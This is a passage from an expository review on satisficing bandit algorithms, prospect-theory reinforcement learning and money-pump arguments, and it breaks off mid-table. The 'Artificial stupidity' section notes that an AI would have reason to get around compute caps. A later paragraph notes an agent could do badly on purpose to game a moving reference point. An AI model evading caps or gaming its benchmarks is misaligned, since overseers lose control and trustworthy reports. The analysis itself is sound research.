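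Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) applied the same idea to people and called it resource-rational analysis. The researcher states the problem that some part of the mind solves, proposes a set of mental procedures and the time and effort each takes, works out which one best uses these limited resources, and tests its predictions against behaviour. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number usually stop too close to it. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, the time saved by stopping early can outweigh the lost accuracy. The approach can also explain some overweighting of rare events. A person who can imagine only a few outcomes of a gamble may choose better if extreme ones come to mind more often than their probability warrants.

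Critics object that almost any behaviour can be rationalised by some resource cost. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote the general point that any policy is optimal under some objective. Suppose, for example, that the robot takes route C, the worst, 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. At β = 0.5 this behaviour is optimal if the robot's default is to take C about 97% of the time.

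An explanation therefore means little if the researcher chose the costs to fit the behaviour being explained. The costs need support from other evidence, such as measured reaction times, or must predict choices in new situations. For example, β and a default fitted to one set of routes should also predict choices when the utilities change. Lieder and Griffiths's procedure includes such tests but allows revisions after a failure, so a success is weaker evidence the more revisions came before it. The objection matters less to an engineer, who can measure the machine's speed and memory.

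### Satisficing when payoffs are unknown

Simon's house seller saw each offer before deciding on it, but often an agent can learn how good an option is only by trying it many times. Computer scientists study this in bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs vary at random around unknown averages. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how far the agent's total expected payoff falls short of that from always choosing the best arm.

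In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) formulate the most direct kind of satisficing, which they call policy satisficing. If at least one arm's average payoff to date is above the aspiration level R, the agent chooses the arm with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an arm at random.

Their main subject is a different rule, risk-sensitive satisficing (RS), which gives each arm the value

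RS = n(E − R)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm and E is its average payoff so far. The agent always picks the arm with the highest value. Suppose one arm has paid out 8 times in 20 tries and another 3 times in 5, each payoff being 1 or 0. If R is 0.7, neither is good enough. Their values are −6 and −0.5, so the agent tries the second, about which it knows less. If R is 0.3, both are good enough and the values are 2 and 1.5. The agent then stays with the first arm, which has the lower average but the longer record. The rule thus favours little-tested arms while the agent is below its aspiration level and well-tested ones once it is above.

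RS also works like a running total for each arm. With R at 0.7, a success adds 0.3 to the total and a failure subtracts 0.7. If an arm succeeds with probability p, its total changes by p − R per try on average. An unsatisfactory arm therefore loses value until the agent switches to another, while a satisfactory arm gains value the longer the agent keeps choosing it.

A maximiser does not know how good the best arm is, so it has to keep returning to rarely tried arms with poor records in case one of them is the best. Its regret must therefore grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. A satisficer can stop adding to its regret because it compares each arm with a fixed number. If an arm's true average is above that number, the chance that its average so far falls below it shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. These chances have a finite sum, so the expected number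 of times that the agent wrongly gives up on the arm is also finite.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure the loss against the aspiration level instead of the best arm. Their satisficing regret counts only the amount by which a chosen arm's true average falls short of the level. For a rule essentially the same as policy satisficing, they proved that each unsatisfactory arm contributes at most

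d + 2/d + 2d/g²

where d is that arm's shortfall and g is the margin by which the best arm exceeds the level. With true averages of 0.8 and 0.5 and a level of 0.6, d is 0.1 and g is 0.2, so the total stays below 25.1 whether the agent makes a thousand choices or a billion. In the worst case it still has to test every arm, but only a limited number of times.

Policy satisficing does badly if no arm reaches the level, because it may go on choosing at random forever. Michel and colleagues therefore designed SAT-UCB, which first tries every arm once and then works as follows:

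1. If any arm's average so far reaches the level, choose one of those arms.
2. If none does, calculate an optimistic estimate for each arm, which is its average plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. If any of these estimates reach the level, pick at random among those arms.
3. If even the optimistic estimates fall short, choose the arm with the highest one. This is what the standard maximising algorithm UCB1 does.

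SAT-UCB has finite satisficing regret if some arm reaches the satisfaction level; otherwise, its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically. In an experiment with 20 arms, four of which were satisfactory, UCB1 kept accumulating regret while SAT-UCB settled on a satisfactory arm. When no arm could reach the level, SAT-UCB did somewhat worse than UCB1 at first and then caught up.

Part of the advantage comes from the more lenient measure. An agent that always chooses an arm averaging 0.8 has no satisficing regret at a level of 0.6, even if another arm averages 0.95. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi obtained finite regret by the ordinary measure, but only with an aspiration level between the averages of the best and second-best arms. At that level only the best arm is satisfactory, so satisficing is the same as maximising. With such a level, RS picked the better of two arms almost every time by the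 millionth choice, although the arms paid out with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. With 100 arms it also had less regret than two standard maximising algorithms. The proof involves approximations, though simulated regret stayed within the bound. A larger problem is that an agent rarely knows where such a level lies.

The bound that Michel and colleagues proved also becomes useless when some unsatisfactory arms are just below the level, because 2/d then grows without limit. This problem is unavoidable when the options form a continuous range, such as prices. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, solved it with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks one of that algorithm's past choices at random, and tests it repeatedly until a cautious estimate of its average drops below the level. Then it starts again. The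 expected loss is finite however close the unsatisfactory options come to the level, and depends on how far the best option exceeds it.

An algorithm with a low average loss can still have rare runs with very large losses. Feng and colleagues found this weakness in SELECT and designed a variant that makes large losses far less likely while keeping the expected loss finite. In ordinary bandit problems, an algorithm can't have both logarithmic expected regret and this protection against extreme losses. For a designer worried about rare failures, this protection may be a better reason to satisfice than the reduced exploration.

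RS fails badly when its aspiration level is out of reach. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated eight arms with random reward probabilities and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. When they set the level to 1.0, which an arm could reach only by giving a reward every time, the regret of standard RS grew in proportion to the number of choices.

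They explain the failure by rewriting the rule. RS ranks arms exactly as if it estimated each arm's payoff by averaging the arm's record with the aspiration level, weighting the record by the arm's share of all tries. When the agent neglects an arm, its estimate drifts back towards the aspiration level, even though the agent forgets nothing. If the level is too high, the estimates for neglected arms eventually exceed the best arm's, and the agent returns to them.

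In the long run the agent divides its tries so that all the accounts fall at the same rate. With two arms that pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 and a level of 1.0, it would choose the better arm five times as often as the worse one. It would keep losing about 67 payoffs per thousand choices compared with always choosing the better arm. A maximiser such as UCB1 would try the worse arm less and less often. If trying an arm can do damage, a satisficer with an unreachable level is therefore more dangerous than a maximiser.

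Shinriki and colleagues also tested a version of RS that lowers the aspiration level as evidence accumulates that the other arms are worse than the leading one. This follows Simon's suggestion that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are scarce. When the level started at 1.0, this version had less regret than both standard RS and SAT-UCB+, a variant of SAT-UCB that performs better in experiments but lacks its guarantee. The adjusted version has no guarantee either, because the proof of finite regret assumes a fixed level between the mean rewards of the two best arms.

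### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limits of this general kind as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limited it to match human ability. They recommend restricting an AGI's computing power and memory, and perhaps giving it some human biases, so that its abilities do not exceed ours by several orders of magnitude. According to *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), the approach aims to keep an AGI no more capable than an average person. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, one of the two added that researchers could use several such limited systems to help design safer ones.

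Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) note in *Artificial Stupidity* that there is no standardised data on human limits, which is a practical obstacle to building agents that share them. Researchers have measured loss aversion hundreds of times, but their estimates still vary widely, so it would be hard to say what a machine with human-like biases should do.

The delivery robot suggests that whether a limited agent is safer depends on its objective. Suppose route C leads through a crowd and the robot correctly gives it the lowest utility. Raising β from 0.5 to 3 cuts the chance of taking C from 12% to 0.02%, so more thinking makes the robot safer. Now suppose the designers overlooked a crowd on route A, which the robot ranks highest. The same change raises the chance of driving through the crowd from 35% to 89%. Artificial stupidity may reduce the damage from a faulty objective, but it can cause more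 accidents when the objective is sound.

Even that protection disappears when computation becomes plentiful, if it depends on computation being scarce. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) shows that an agent with no computational resources follows its default policy, and that it becomes a perfect maximiser as β grows without limit. At β = 10, the robot with the faulty objective would take route A 99.99% of the time. The same problem applies to a bounded-optimal program, because the best program for a fast enough machine may be one that maximises. It also applies to a seller who stops early only because looking at offers is costly. Safe behaviour on slow hardware is therefore weak evidence about how the same design will behave on faster hardware.

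Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose that designers impose limits on machines. Such limits need not disappear as computers improve, but someone has to maintain them. An owner who lifts a cap on computing power gets a more capable product, and a machine with almost any objective has a reason to get around the cap, since extra computing power could help it achieve more of that objective. A cap on each machine also does little to limit what thousands of copies can do together. Human biases copied into a machine might last longer, but only if they are part of its decision rule. If a bias comes from a shortcut that saves effort, as resource-rational analysis holds for some human biases, a machine with computing power to spare does not need the shortcut.

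The softmax formula can also express a limit that does not depend on scarce computation. Designers can fix 1/β as a penalty for departing from a default policy they trust, and faster hardware will not weaken it. Nor will faster hardware weaken an aspiration level chosen for safety rather than to save effort. Neither limit makes a machine safe if the default policy is harmful or the aspiration level can be reached in a harmful way.

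## Learning algorithms that maximise prospect-theoretic value

A bandit agent faces the same options every time it chooses, but in most tasks an action affects what happens next. When a traffic controller turns one light green, for example, a queue builds up at another. Reinforcement learning trains an agent for such tasks by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. The total reward from one run of the task is called the return, and standard algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return. A designer who wants the agent to treat risk as people do can have it maximise the CPT value of the return instead, but this requires changes to the standard algorithms.

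### The value of a random return

If X is the return, its CPT value is

C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

Here u⁺(X) is the subjective value of a gain, or zero if the return is a loss, and u⁻(X) is the subjective size of a loss, or zero if the return is a gain. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ distort the probabilities that u⁺(X) and u⁻(X) exceed each level z. Without them, each integral is an ordinary average. The formula is CPT's ranked weighting in a form that also covers returns that can take any value.

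An agent can learn an expected return by keeping a running average. It needs the whole distribution of returns to learn a CPT value, because the weight of each return depends on its rank. For example, a return with a 10% chance gets less weight if a better return is also possible.

Standard algorithms also rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation. This allows an agent to solve the last step first and work backwards. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reaching a second stage, where it can take either a sure $40 or a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise gets nothing. Working backwards, it would choose the $40, because the gamble is worth only $37 to it. But from the start, planning to take the $40 gives it a 50% chance of $40, which is worth $15 to the agent, while planning to gamble gives it a 25% chance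 of $100, which is worth $25. The best policy for the whole return therefore includes a choice that looks wrong at the second stage, which raises the separate problem of whether the agent would stick to the plan.

The best policy may also have to randomise, which is never necessary for maximising an expected return in a finite task. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with an invented weighting function that gives half the total weight to the best 10% of outcomes. Action A always pays 1, while B pays either 1.5 or nothing, with equal probability. Always choosing A has a CPT value of 1 and always choosing B has a value of 1.08, but choosing B one time in five raises the value to 1.19. That mixture gives the agent a 10% chance of receiving 1.5, which matches the share of outcomes that the function overweights,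 and only a 10% chance of receiving nothing.

The 1992 parameters can have the same effect. For example, an agent with these parameters values a 50% chance of $10 at $3.74 and a 5% chance of $40 at $3.99, but a coin toss between the two gambles at $4.79. Choosing the coin toss over the first gamble lowers the agent's average winnings from $5 to $3.50.

Lepel and Barakat also show that a policy can reach the highest possible CPT value using only the current state, the time and the reward collected so far, so the agent does not have to remember its whole history. Without probability weighting, such a policy does not need to randomise either.

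### Sorting simulated returns

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to combine the two fields. To estimate the CPT value of a policy, they simulate it n times and sort the returns from lowest to highest. If X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest, the estimate for gains is

Σ u⁺(X₍ᵢ₎) × [w⁺((n − i + 1)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n)]

Their version is shifted by one rank, which makes no difference when n is large. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst.

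Suppose four runs return $100, $60, $40 and $10. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 0.25, while the estimator gives them weights of 0.29, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.43. The best run and especially the worst one get more weight than the two in the middle. The estimated certainty equivalent is $45, compared with an average of $52.50.

Prashanth and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the returns, the estimate converges to the true CPT value as the number of simulated runs grows. The speed of convergence depends on how steep the weighting function is. If its slope is limited, halving the error takes about four times as many runs, as for an ordinary average. The 1992 function becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1, so halving the guaranteed error for gains takes nearly ten times as many runs. More runs are needed because the steepness gives rare returns a large influence on the estimate,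 and few runs include them.

To improve the policy, they use a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), and call the result CPT-SPSA. The policy has adjustable parameters, and each round has three steps:

1. Nudge every parameter slightly up or down, at random.
2. Simulate the policy with these nudges and with the opposite ones, and estimate the CPT value of both versions.
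3. Move the parameters towards the version with the higher value, further if the difference is large.

An estimate from a limited number of runs is biased, so the number of runs has to grow from round to round. The parameters then converge to a point where the CPT value is flat, which may be a local peak instead of the best policy.

Prashanth and colleagues tried CPT-SPSA on traffic lights in a simulated road network. They took the delays under pre-timed signals as the reference point, so a shorter delay was a gain and a longer one a loss. They calculated a CPT value for each path through the network and averaged these values, weighted by the share of road users on each path. For comparison, they trained one version that kept the value function but left out the probability weighting, and another that optimised the average delay. They trained each version for 200 rounds and then tested it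 in 100 simulations.

The CPT version had the highest CPT values, followed by the version with only the value function and then the version for average delay. This ranking was to be expected, since only the CPT version was trained on CPT value, but the experiment does show that the three objectives lead to different policies. The pre-timed signals scored −46.14 even though their own delays were the reference point, presumably because delays vary and losses count for more than gains. No drivers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would prefer the CPT version. That depends on whether the 1992 parameters describe how drivers feel about delays.

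Prashanth and colleagues also argue that overweighting small probabilities can make up for errors in an agent's model. In their example, an agent chooses between a 0.1% chance of $10,000 and a sure $11. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes the $11, but it should gamble if the true probability is 0.2%. A CPT agent with the 1992 parameters gambles in both cases, so the error does not affect its choice. But this is only because it greatly overvalues long shots. It values the gamble at about $81 when the probability is 0.1% and $129 when it is 0.2%, many times the average payoff.

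### Following the gradient

When a policy has many parameters, nudging them all at once gives little information about the effect of any single one. Standard policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by looking at the actions within each run. They make the actions in a run more likely in proportion to its return. Lepel and Barakat proved that the same approach works for CPT if a different number, φ(R), takes the place of the return R:

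gradient = E[φ(R) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

φ(v) = ∫₀^{u⁺(v)} w⁺′(P(u⁺(R′) > z)) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(v)} w⁻′(P(u⁻(R′) > z)) dz

In these formulas, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action at time t given the history so far, R′ is the return of another run of the same policy, and w′ is the slope of the weighting function. The slope is steep at small probabilities, so φ gives extra credit for the part of a gain that few other runs reach. Without distortion, φ(R) equals R and the method becomes the standard one. The algorithm estimates φ by sorting the returns of a second batch of runs.

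The number of runs the algorithm needs for an accurate gradient grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Like CPT-SPSA, it converges to points where the gradient of the CPT value is zero. However, the proofs exclude weighting functions that are infinitely steep at the ends, such as the 1992 function. A designer can limit the slope at the ends so that the proofs apply, but that changes the weights of the rare events whose probabilities people exaggerate most.

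Lepel and Barakat compared the two algorithms on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. CPT-SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while the policy-gradient method continued to perform well. They also checked that their algorithm can learn to randomise. In the example with actions A and B, the ideal policy chooses A 80% of the time. Over 100 training runs for each batch size, the learned policies came closer to 80% as the batches grew.

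Another experiment tested the reflection effect. In one task, the agent chose between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In a second task, the same amounts were losses. An ordinary agent gambled in the first task and took the sure loss in the second, since these options have the better averages. An agent with a standard form of risk aversion took the sure option in both tasks. Only the CPT agent took the sure gain and gambled with losses.

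This result depends on the parameters. Lepel and Barakat used an exponent of 0.6 in the value function, which curves it much more than the 1992 exponent of 0.88. With the full set of 1992 parameters, an even chance of losing 5 is as bad as a sure loss of 2.04, so the agent would narrowly prefer to lose 2 for certain. The stronger curvature would produce the reversal even without probability weighting, so an expected-utility agent with the same S-shaped function and reference point would make the same choices.

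In a more realistic task, the agent managed a house with solar panels and a battery, and bought and sold electricity over 24 hours. Lepel and Barakat trained it with three weighting functions and ran the resulting policies 10,000 times for each function. With a function that gave extra weight to bad outcomes, the agent kept electricity in the battery until late in the day, and its worst results were less bad than with the other two. With one that gave extra weight to good outcomes, it sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy electricity back later, and its best results were the highest of the three. With the third function, which did not distort probabilities, it earned the most on average. Weighting functions can evidently control an agent's attitude to risk, whether or not they match the way people weight probabilities.

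### Distorting every step

The Bellman equation fails for the CPT value of the total return, but a designer can keep an equation of the same form by changing the objective. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, apply the distortion at every step. Their version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, uses the rule

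Q(s, a) = CPT[c(s, a) + d × V(s′)]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in situation s, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and d is a discount that makes later costs count for less. They proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution, again for weighting functions that are less steep than the 1992 one. Unlike the methods for the total return, this one can learn from each step without waiting for the run to end.

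In the earlier two-stage example, an agent that distorts each step takes the sure $40 at the second stage, while one that distorts the total return gambles for the $100. Distorting each step can also make the agent's attitude to the same risk depend on how the designer divides up time. A 25% chance of a prize has a weight of 0.29 if a single draw decides it. If the prize instead requires two successive successes with a 50% chance each, and the agent distorts both, the weight is 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18.

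Which objective is more humanlike presumably depends on the task. A driver may care about the total delay on a journey, while a gambler may react to each spin of the wheel.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested two algorithms of this kind, CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic, on grids where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Each move went in the intended direction 90% of the time. In the larger grid, an ordinary square cost 1 and the four obstacles cost 10, 20, 30 and 40. The table shows the average number of visits to each obstacle over 100 runs:

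| Cost of the obstacle | Ordinary Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is probably too large for attitudes to risk to explain. An agent that minimises expected cost has no reason to make about 30 visits to a square that costs 10 when other squares cost 1. The CPT agents also had lower total costs in most runs, although ordinary Q-learning is meant to minimise expected cost. The Q-learning agent had probably not finished learning. Loss aversion cannot explain the difference either, because all the costs were on the same side of the reference point and the value function left out the factor of 2.25.

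Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their agents behave more like a human user, who might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle. But they observed no human users, and neither did Prashanth and colleagues or Lepel and Barakat. All three projects show that CPT agents behave differently from risk-neutral ones, but almost any change of objective could produce a difference. To show that CPT agents behave more like people, researchers would need to give people the same task and compare their choices with those of several kinds of agent, including ones with simpler forms of risk aversion.

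Even a close match would not prove that people or other agents maximise CPT value. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that maximise ordinary expected reward but can fall into a catastrophic state. Across 495 configurations, these agents had S-shaped value functions and were more sensitive to losses than to gains. Near the catastrophic state, they chose safe actions when conditions were improving, even if a risky action had a higher immediate payoff, and risky actions when conditions were deteriorating. A loss near that state can deprive the agent of future rewards, so the agent has reason to avoid it even without a special dislike of losses. When conditions are deteriorating towards catastrophe anyway, a risky action may be the only way to avoid it. A designer who wants an agent to be cautious near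 a catastrophe may therefore be able to achieve this by including the catastrophe in the task, without distorting rewards or probabilities.

### Known risks and several agents

The learning algorithms approach the right answer gradually and give no measure of how close they are. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the case where the agent already knows all the probabilities. It finds the best CPT value of the total outcome to any chosen precision, although the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the paper's main setting, the payoff depends only on which final state the agent reaches, so the best policy does not need to track past rewards, though it may have to randomise.

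Brihaye and colleagues illustrate the objective with a coupon for a bet. The holder can use it for a 95% chance of winning €20, or pay €5 extra for a bet with a 51% chance of a net gain of €50, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing the €5. The second bet has the higher expected value, €23.30 against €19, but they calculate a CPT value of 10.19 for it and 11.07 for the first. With a sequence of coupons, the agent would have to plan all the bets together.

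When several agents interact, each also distorts the risks posed by the others' behaviour. A simulated driver might, for example, give too much weight to the small chance that another car fails to stop. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) models two players who use CPT and reason about each other's thinking only to a limited depth. According to the review *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this model uses the step-by-step form of CPT. Ghaemi and Ramezani Moghaddam (2024) also use this form in *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their learning agents reach an equilibrium in which no agent can improve its outcome, as measured by its own distorted valuation, by changing its policy alone.

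Later papers differ in which agents distort rewards or probabilities. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) trains agents over a range of CPT parameters, so that designers have policies for people with different attitudes to risk without first collecting data on them. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs simulated humans who follow prospect theory with AI agents that maximise expected utility, and has them learn in repeated games. In *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026), players compete for partners whose value they must learn. The paper's formula distorts the probabilities of rewards but not the rewards themselves, so it leaves out loss aversion.

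### Where to put the reference point

Every objective that separates gains from losses needs a reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman gave no rule for choosing one. The choice can reverse an agent's behaviour. With a reference point of 0 and the 1992 parameters, an agent prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 5 or nothing. If the designer moves the reference point to 5, the same options become a sure loss of 3 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. The agent now gambles, because it treats the gamble as equivalent to a sure loss of only 2.04. A designer who uses an ambitious target as the reference point may therefore get an agent that takes risks whenever it falls short of the target.

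The same thing could happen in the traffic experiment if engineers improved the pre-timed signals that serve as the reference point. Some delays that used to count as gains would then count as losses, and the controller might start to favour settings that usually work well but occasionally cause very long delays.

Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point of an agent that traded bitcoin, using market data from 2018 to 2022. Lower reference points led to higher CPT values, because more of the returns counted as gains. An agent with a higher value was therefore not necessarily the better trader. Lepel and Barakat recommend learning the reference point from data about the people concerned. They give the example of pain that falls from 7 to 5 on a scale, which means something different to a patient who regards 5 as normal than to one who regards 3 as normal.

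The designer also has to decide whether the reference point moves during the task. Suppose an agent has just lost $100 and can bet another $100 on a fair coin toss. If the reference point stays fixed, stopping means a loss of $100, while betting means an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. To the agent, the bet is as bad as a sure loss of $82, so the agent takes it. If the reference point moves to the agent's new wealth, the agent sees an even chance of winning or losing $100 and refuses, because it would need a prize of at least $274 to accept. Agents with the same value and weighting functions can therefore differ in whether they chase their losses.

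A moving reference point can also create a bad incentive. If it follows the agent's own results, the agent can make its later results look better by first doing badly. A traffic controller that compares each month's delays with the previous month's could benefit from an occasional very slow month. If the reference point is what users expect, the agent could lower their expectations instead of improving the service. A benchmark the agent cannot influence, such as simulated delays under pre-timed signals, avoids this problem, though it may come to differ from what people regard as a loss.

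## Whether prospect-theory agents keep their plans and can be exploited

An agent that distorts probabilities may plan to gamble for $100 but then prefer a sure $40 when the time comes to choose. This is called dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to break it although nothing unforeseen has happened. A trader who understands the agent can profit from these reversals, which is the main theoretical argument against giving a machine such preferences.

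### Money pumps

The classic version of the argument concerns circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, and a trader persuades it to swap A for C and then C for B. The trader then offers A in return for B and a small fee, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B. The agent has A again but has lost the fee, and the trader can repeat the process.

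This pump is an argument for transitivity, which is part of the ordering axiom. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it covers only circles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity. He adds that critics dispute both that circular preferences lead to exploitation and that being exploitable makes an agent irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs pumps against agents who violate each axiom of expected utility theory. He finds the arguments compelling for transitivity, independence and completeness (the requirement that an agent can compare any two options), but his case for continuity is weaker.

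An agent that follows CPT with a fixed reference point assigns every gamble a single number, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. But it violates independence, which *On The Independence Axiom* describes as the axiom that contributes most to expected utility theory. The following money pump exploits that violation. It uses the 1992 parameters and begins with a ticket that pays $40 if a coin lands heads.

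1. The trader offers to replace the ticket with one that gives a 50% chance of $90 if the coin lands heads. The agent values its own ticket at $15 and the new one, a 25% chance of $90, at $22. It accepts.
2. The coin lands. On tails, both tickets are worthless.
3. On heads, the agent holds a 50% chance of $90, which it now values at $34. The trader offers $35 for it, and the agent accepts.

The agent started with a 50% chance of $40 and ends up with a 50% chance of $35, so it has a 50% chance of getting $5 less and has gained nothing in return.

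This pump cannot exploit an agent that merely has a concave utility function. An agent with u(x) = √x also prefers a sure $35 to a 50% chance of $90, but it has the same preference before the toss, because the toss halves both expected utilities. It therefore refuses the first swap. It will pay to avoid risk, but it gets the reduction in risk it paid for. The pump also fails against a loss-averse agent if the agent's reference point never moves and it does not distort probabilities, because loss aversion is then only a kink in an ordinary utility function.

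An agent's choices can again form a cycle if its reference point moves, even though its preferences are transitive under either reference point. Suppose an agent with the 1992 parameters holds a ticket with a 50% chance of $100. If it measures outcomes from its present cash, it sees the prize as a gain and will sell the ticket for $38. If a trader then gets it to think it is owed the $100, it sees itself as $62 short and will pay $55 to buy the ticket back. It then has the same ticket as before and $17 less. A trader can exploit the agent this way only by influencing its reference point, for example through how an offer is described.

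### A gambler who plans to stop

Dynamic inconsistency can cost an agent money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. The economist Nicholas Barberis showed this in 2012 with a model of a casino where a gambler can make up to five even-odds bets and leave at any time. The reference point is the money the gambler came in with. Barberis calculated the value of every possible strategy for more than 8,000 combinations of CPT parameters. Gamblers who did not foresee that they would change their minds typically planned to leave if they were losing and play on if they were winning, but they ended up playing on when they were losing and leaving when they were winning.

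An example with up to five fair $10 bets shows why. It uses the 1992 parameters, but lowers loss aversion from 2.25 to 1.31, the average that Walasek and colleagues found for mixed gambles, because at 2.25 the gambler would not enter for only five bets. The gambler plans to keep betting only while ahead. This gives a 50% chance of losing $10, a 31% chance of breaking even and a 19% chance of winning something, up to $50. The plan breaks even on average, but the gambler overweights the small chance of a large win and so values the plan as much as a certain gain of $1.16.

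Suppose the gambler loses the first bet. The plan was to leave at this point, because one more bet would have replaced a 50% chance of being down $10 with a 25% chance of being down $20. Before the first bet, those probabilities had weights of 0.45 and 0.29. Losing $20 feels 1.84 times as bad as losing $10, and 0.29 × 1.84 = 0.54 is more than 0.45, so leaving looked better. After the loss, the $10 is certain and has a weight of 1, while the chance of being down $20 is 50% and has a weight of 0.45. Since 0.45 × 1.84 = 0.84 is less than 1, the gambler plays on. The calculation also favors playing on after each further loss, so someone who meant to risk $10 can lose $50. A gambler who wins the first three bets takes the $30 and leaves, despite having planned to continue.

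### A gambler who never stops

Five even bets are a mild test because the gambling soon has to end. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack (2015) proved that when the game can go on, a naive CPT agent, one unaware that its preferences will change, never stops. This holds even if the agent loses money on average at an arbitrarily fast rate.

The proof starts with a single small bet that has a low chance of a relatively large gain and a high chance of a slight loss. An agent that overweights small probabilities enough wants some bet of this kind at any level of wealth, even on unfair terms. For example, a $1 bet on one number in French roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of winning $35 and loses 2.7 cents on average. An agent with all the 1992 parameters, including loss aversion of 2.25, values this bet at about 13 cents.

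If no single bet has this shape, the agent can create one by planning to stop after either a small loss or a large win. When it reaches either limit, it keeps gambling because a new plan of the same kind now looks better than leaving. In a casino with unfavourable odds, it will go on until it is bankrupt. Ebert and Strack show that an agent deciding when to cash in an investment similarly never does so, and ends up with nothing, even if it could have taken a profit immediately.

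The result needs three assumptions:

- **Probability weighting outweighs loss aversion.** It is enough that the agent overweights extremely unlikely gains, and underweights extremely likely losses, by more than its loss-aversion coefficient. The commonly used parameters satisfy the assumption. With the 1992 curves and loss aversion of 2.25, a bet can be attractive in this way with a chance of winning as high as 7.2%.
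- **The agent is naive.** At every moment it looks for a plan that is better than stopping, and believes that it will carry the plan out.
- **Small, lopsided bets remain available.** Barberis's gambler has to stop because five even bets leave no time to build one. In a numerical example, Ebert and Strack replaced those bets with roulette bets on a single number, and the agent played until the end however long the game lasted.

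The location of the reference point makes no difference, even if it moves during the game, but probability weighting is essential. A risk-averse expected-utility agent immediately quits every fair or unfavourable game, and even most of the extremely risk-seeking agents stop if the odds are bad enough and the swings are small enough.

The theorem also depends on which plans the agent may consider. Ebert and Strack allowed it to base its decision only on how the game had gone. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that an agent that can also randomise may stop voluntarily. At some point its best plan might be to toss a coin and leave on heads, and then it does leave half the time. This narrows the result, but an agent that stops only when a coin lands heads can still lose a great deal first.

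Commitment helps more reliably. If the gambler in the five-bet example gives the plan to someone who will enforce it, the most it can lose is $10. He, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model*, found that a gambler who commits in advance can do strictly better, by its own distorted valuation, than with the strategies Barberis considered. Hu, Obloj and Zhou, in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, derived the best rule for such a gambler when there is a deadline and the gambler can randomise. Commitment makes the agent keep its plan, but does not stop it from planning to buy overpriced long shots.

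### Profits without limit

A firm that designs the bets can profit much more than a casino. In *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved that the firm's expected profit from a single gamble has no upper limit, under conditions that nearly all the prospect-theory formulas in the literature satisfy. For any gamble, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer, so standard models of a market for gambles have no equilibrium.

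The 1992 parameters show how this can happen. Each ticket in the table costs the seller $1 on average:

| Ticket | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|
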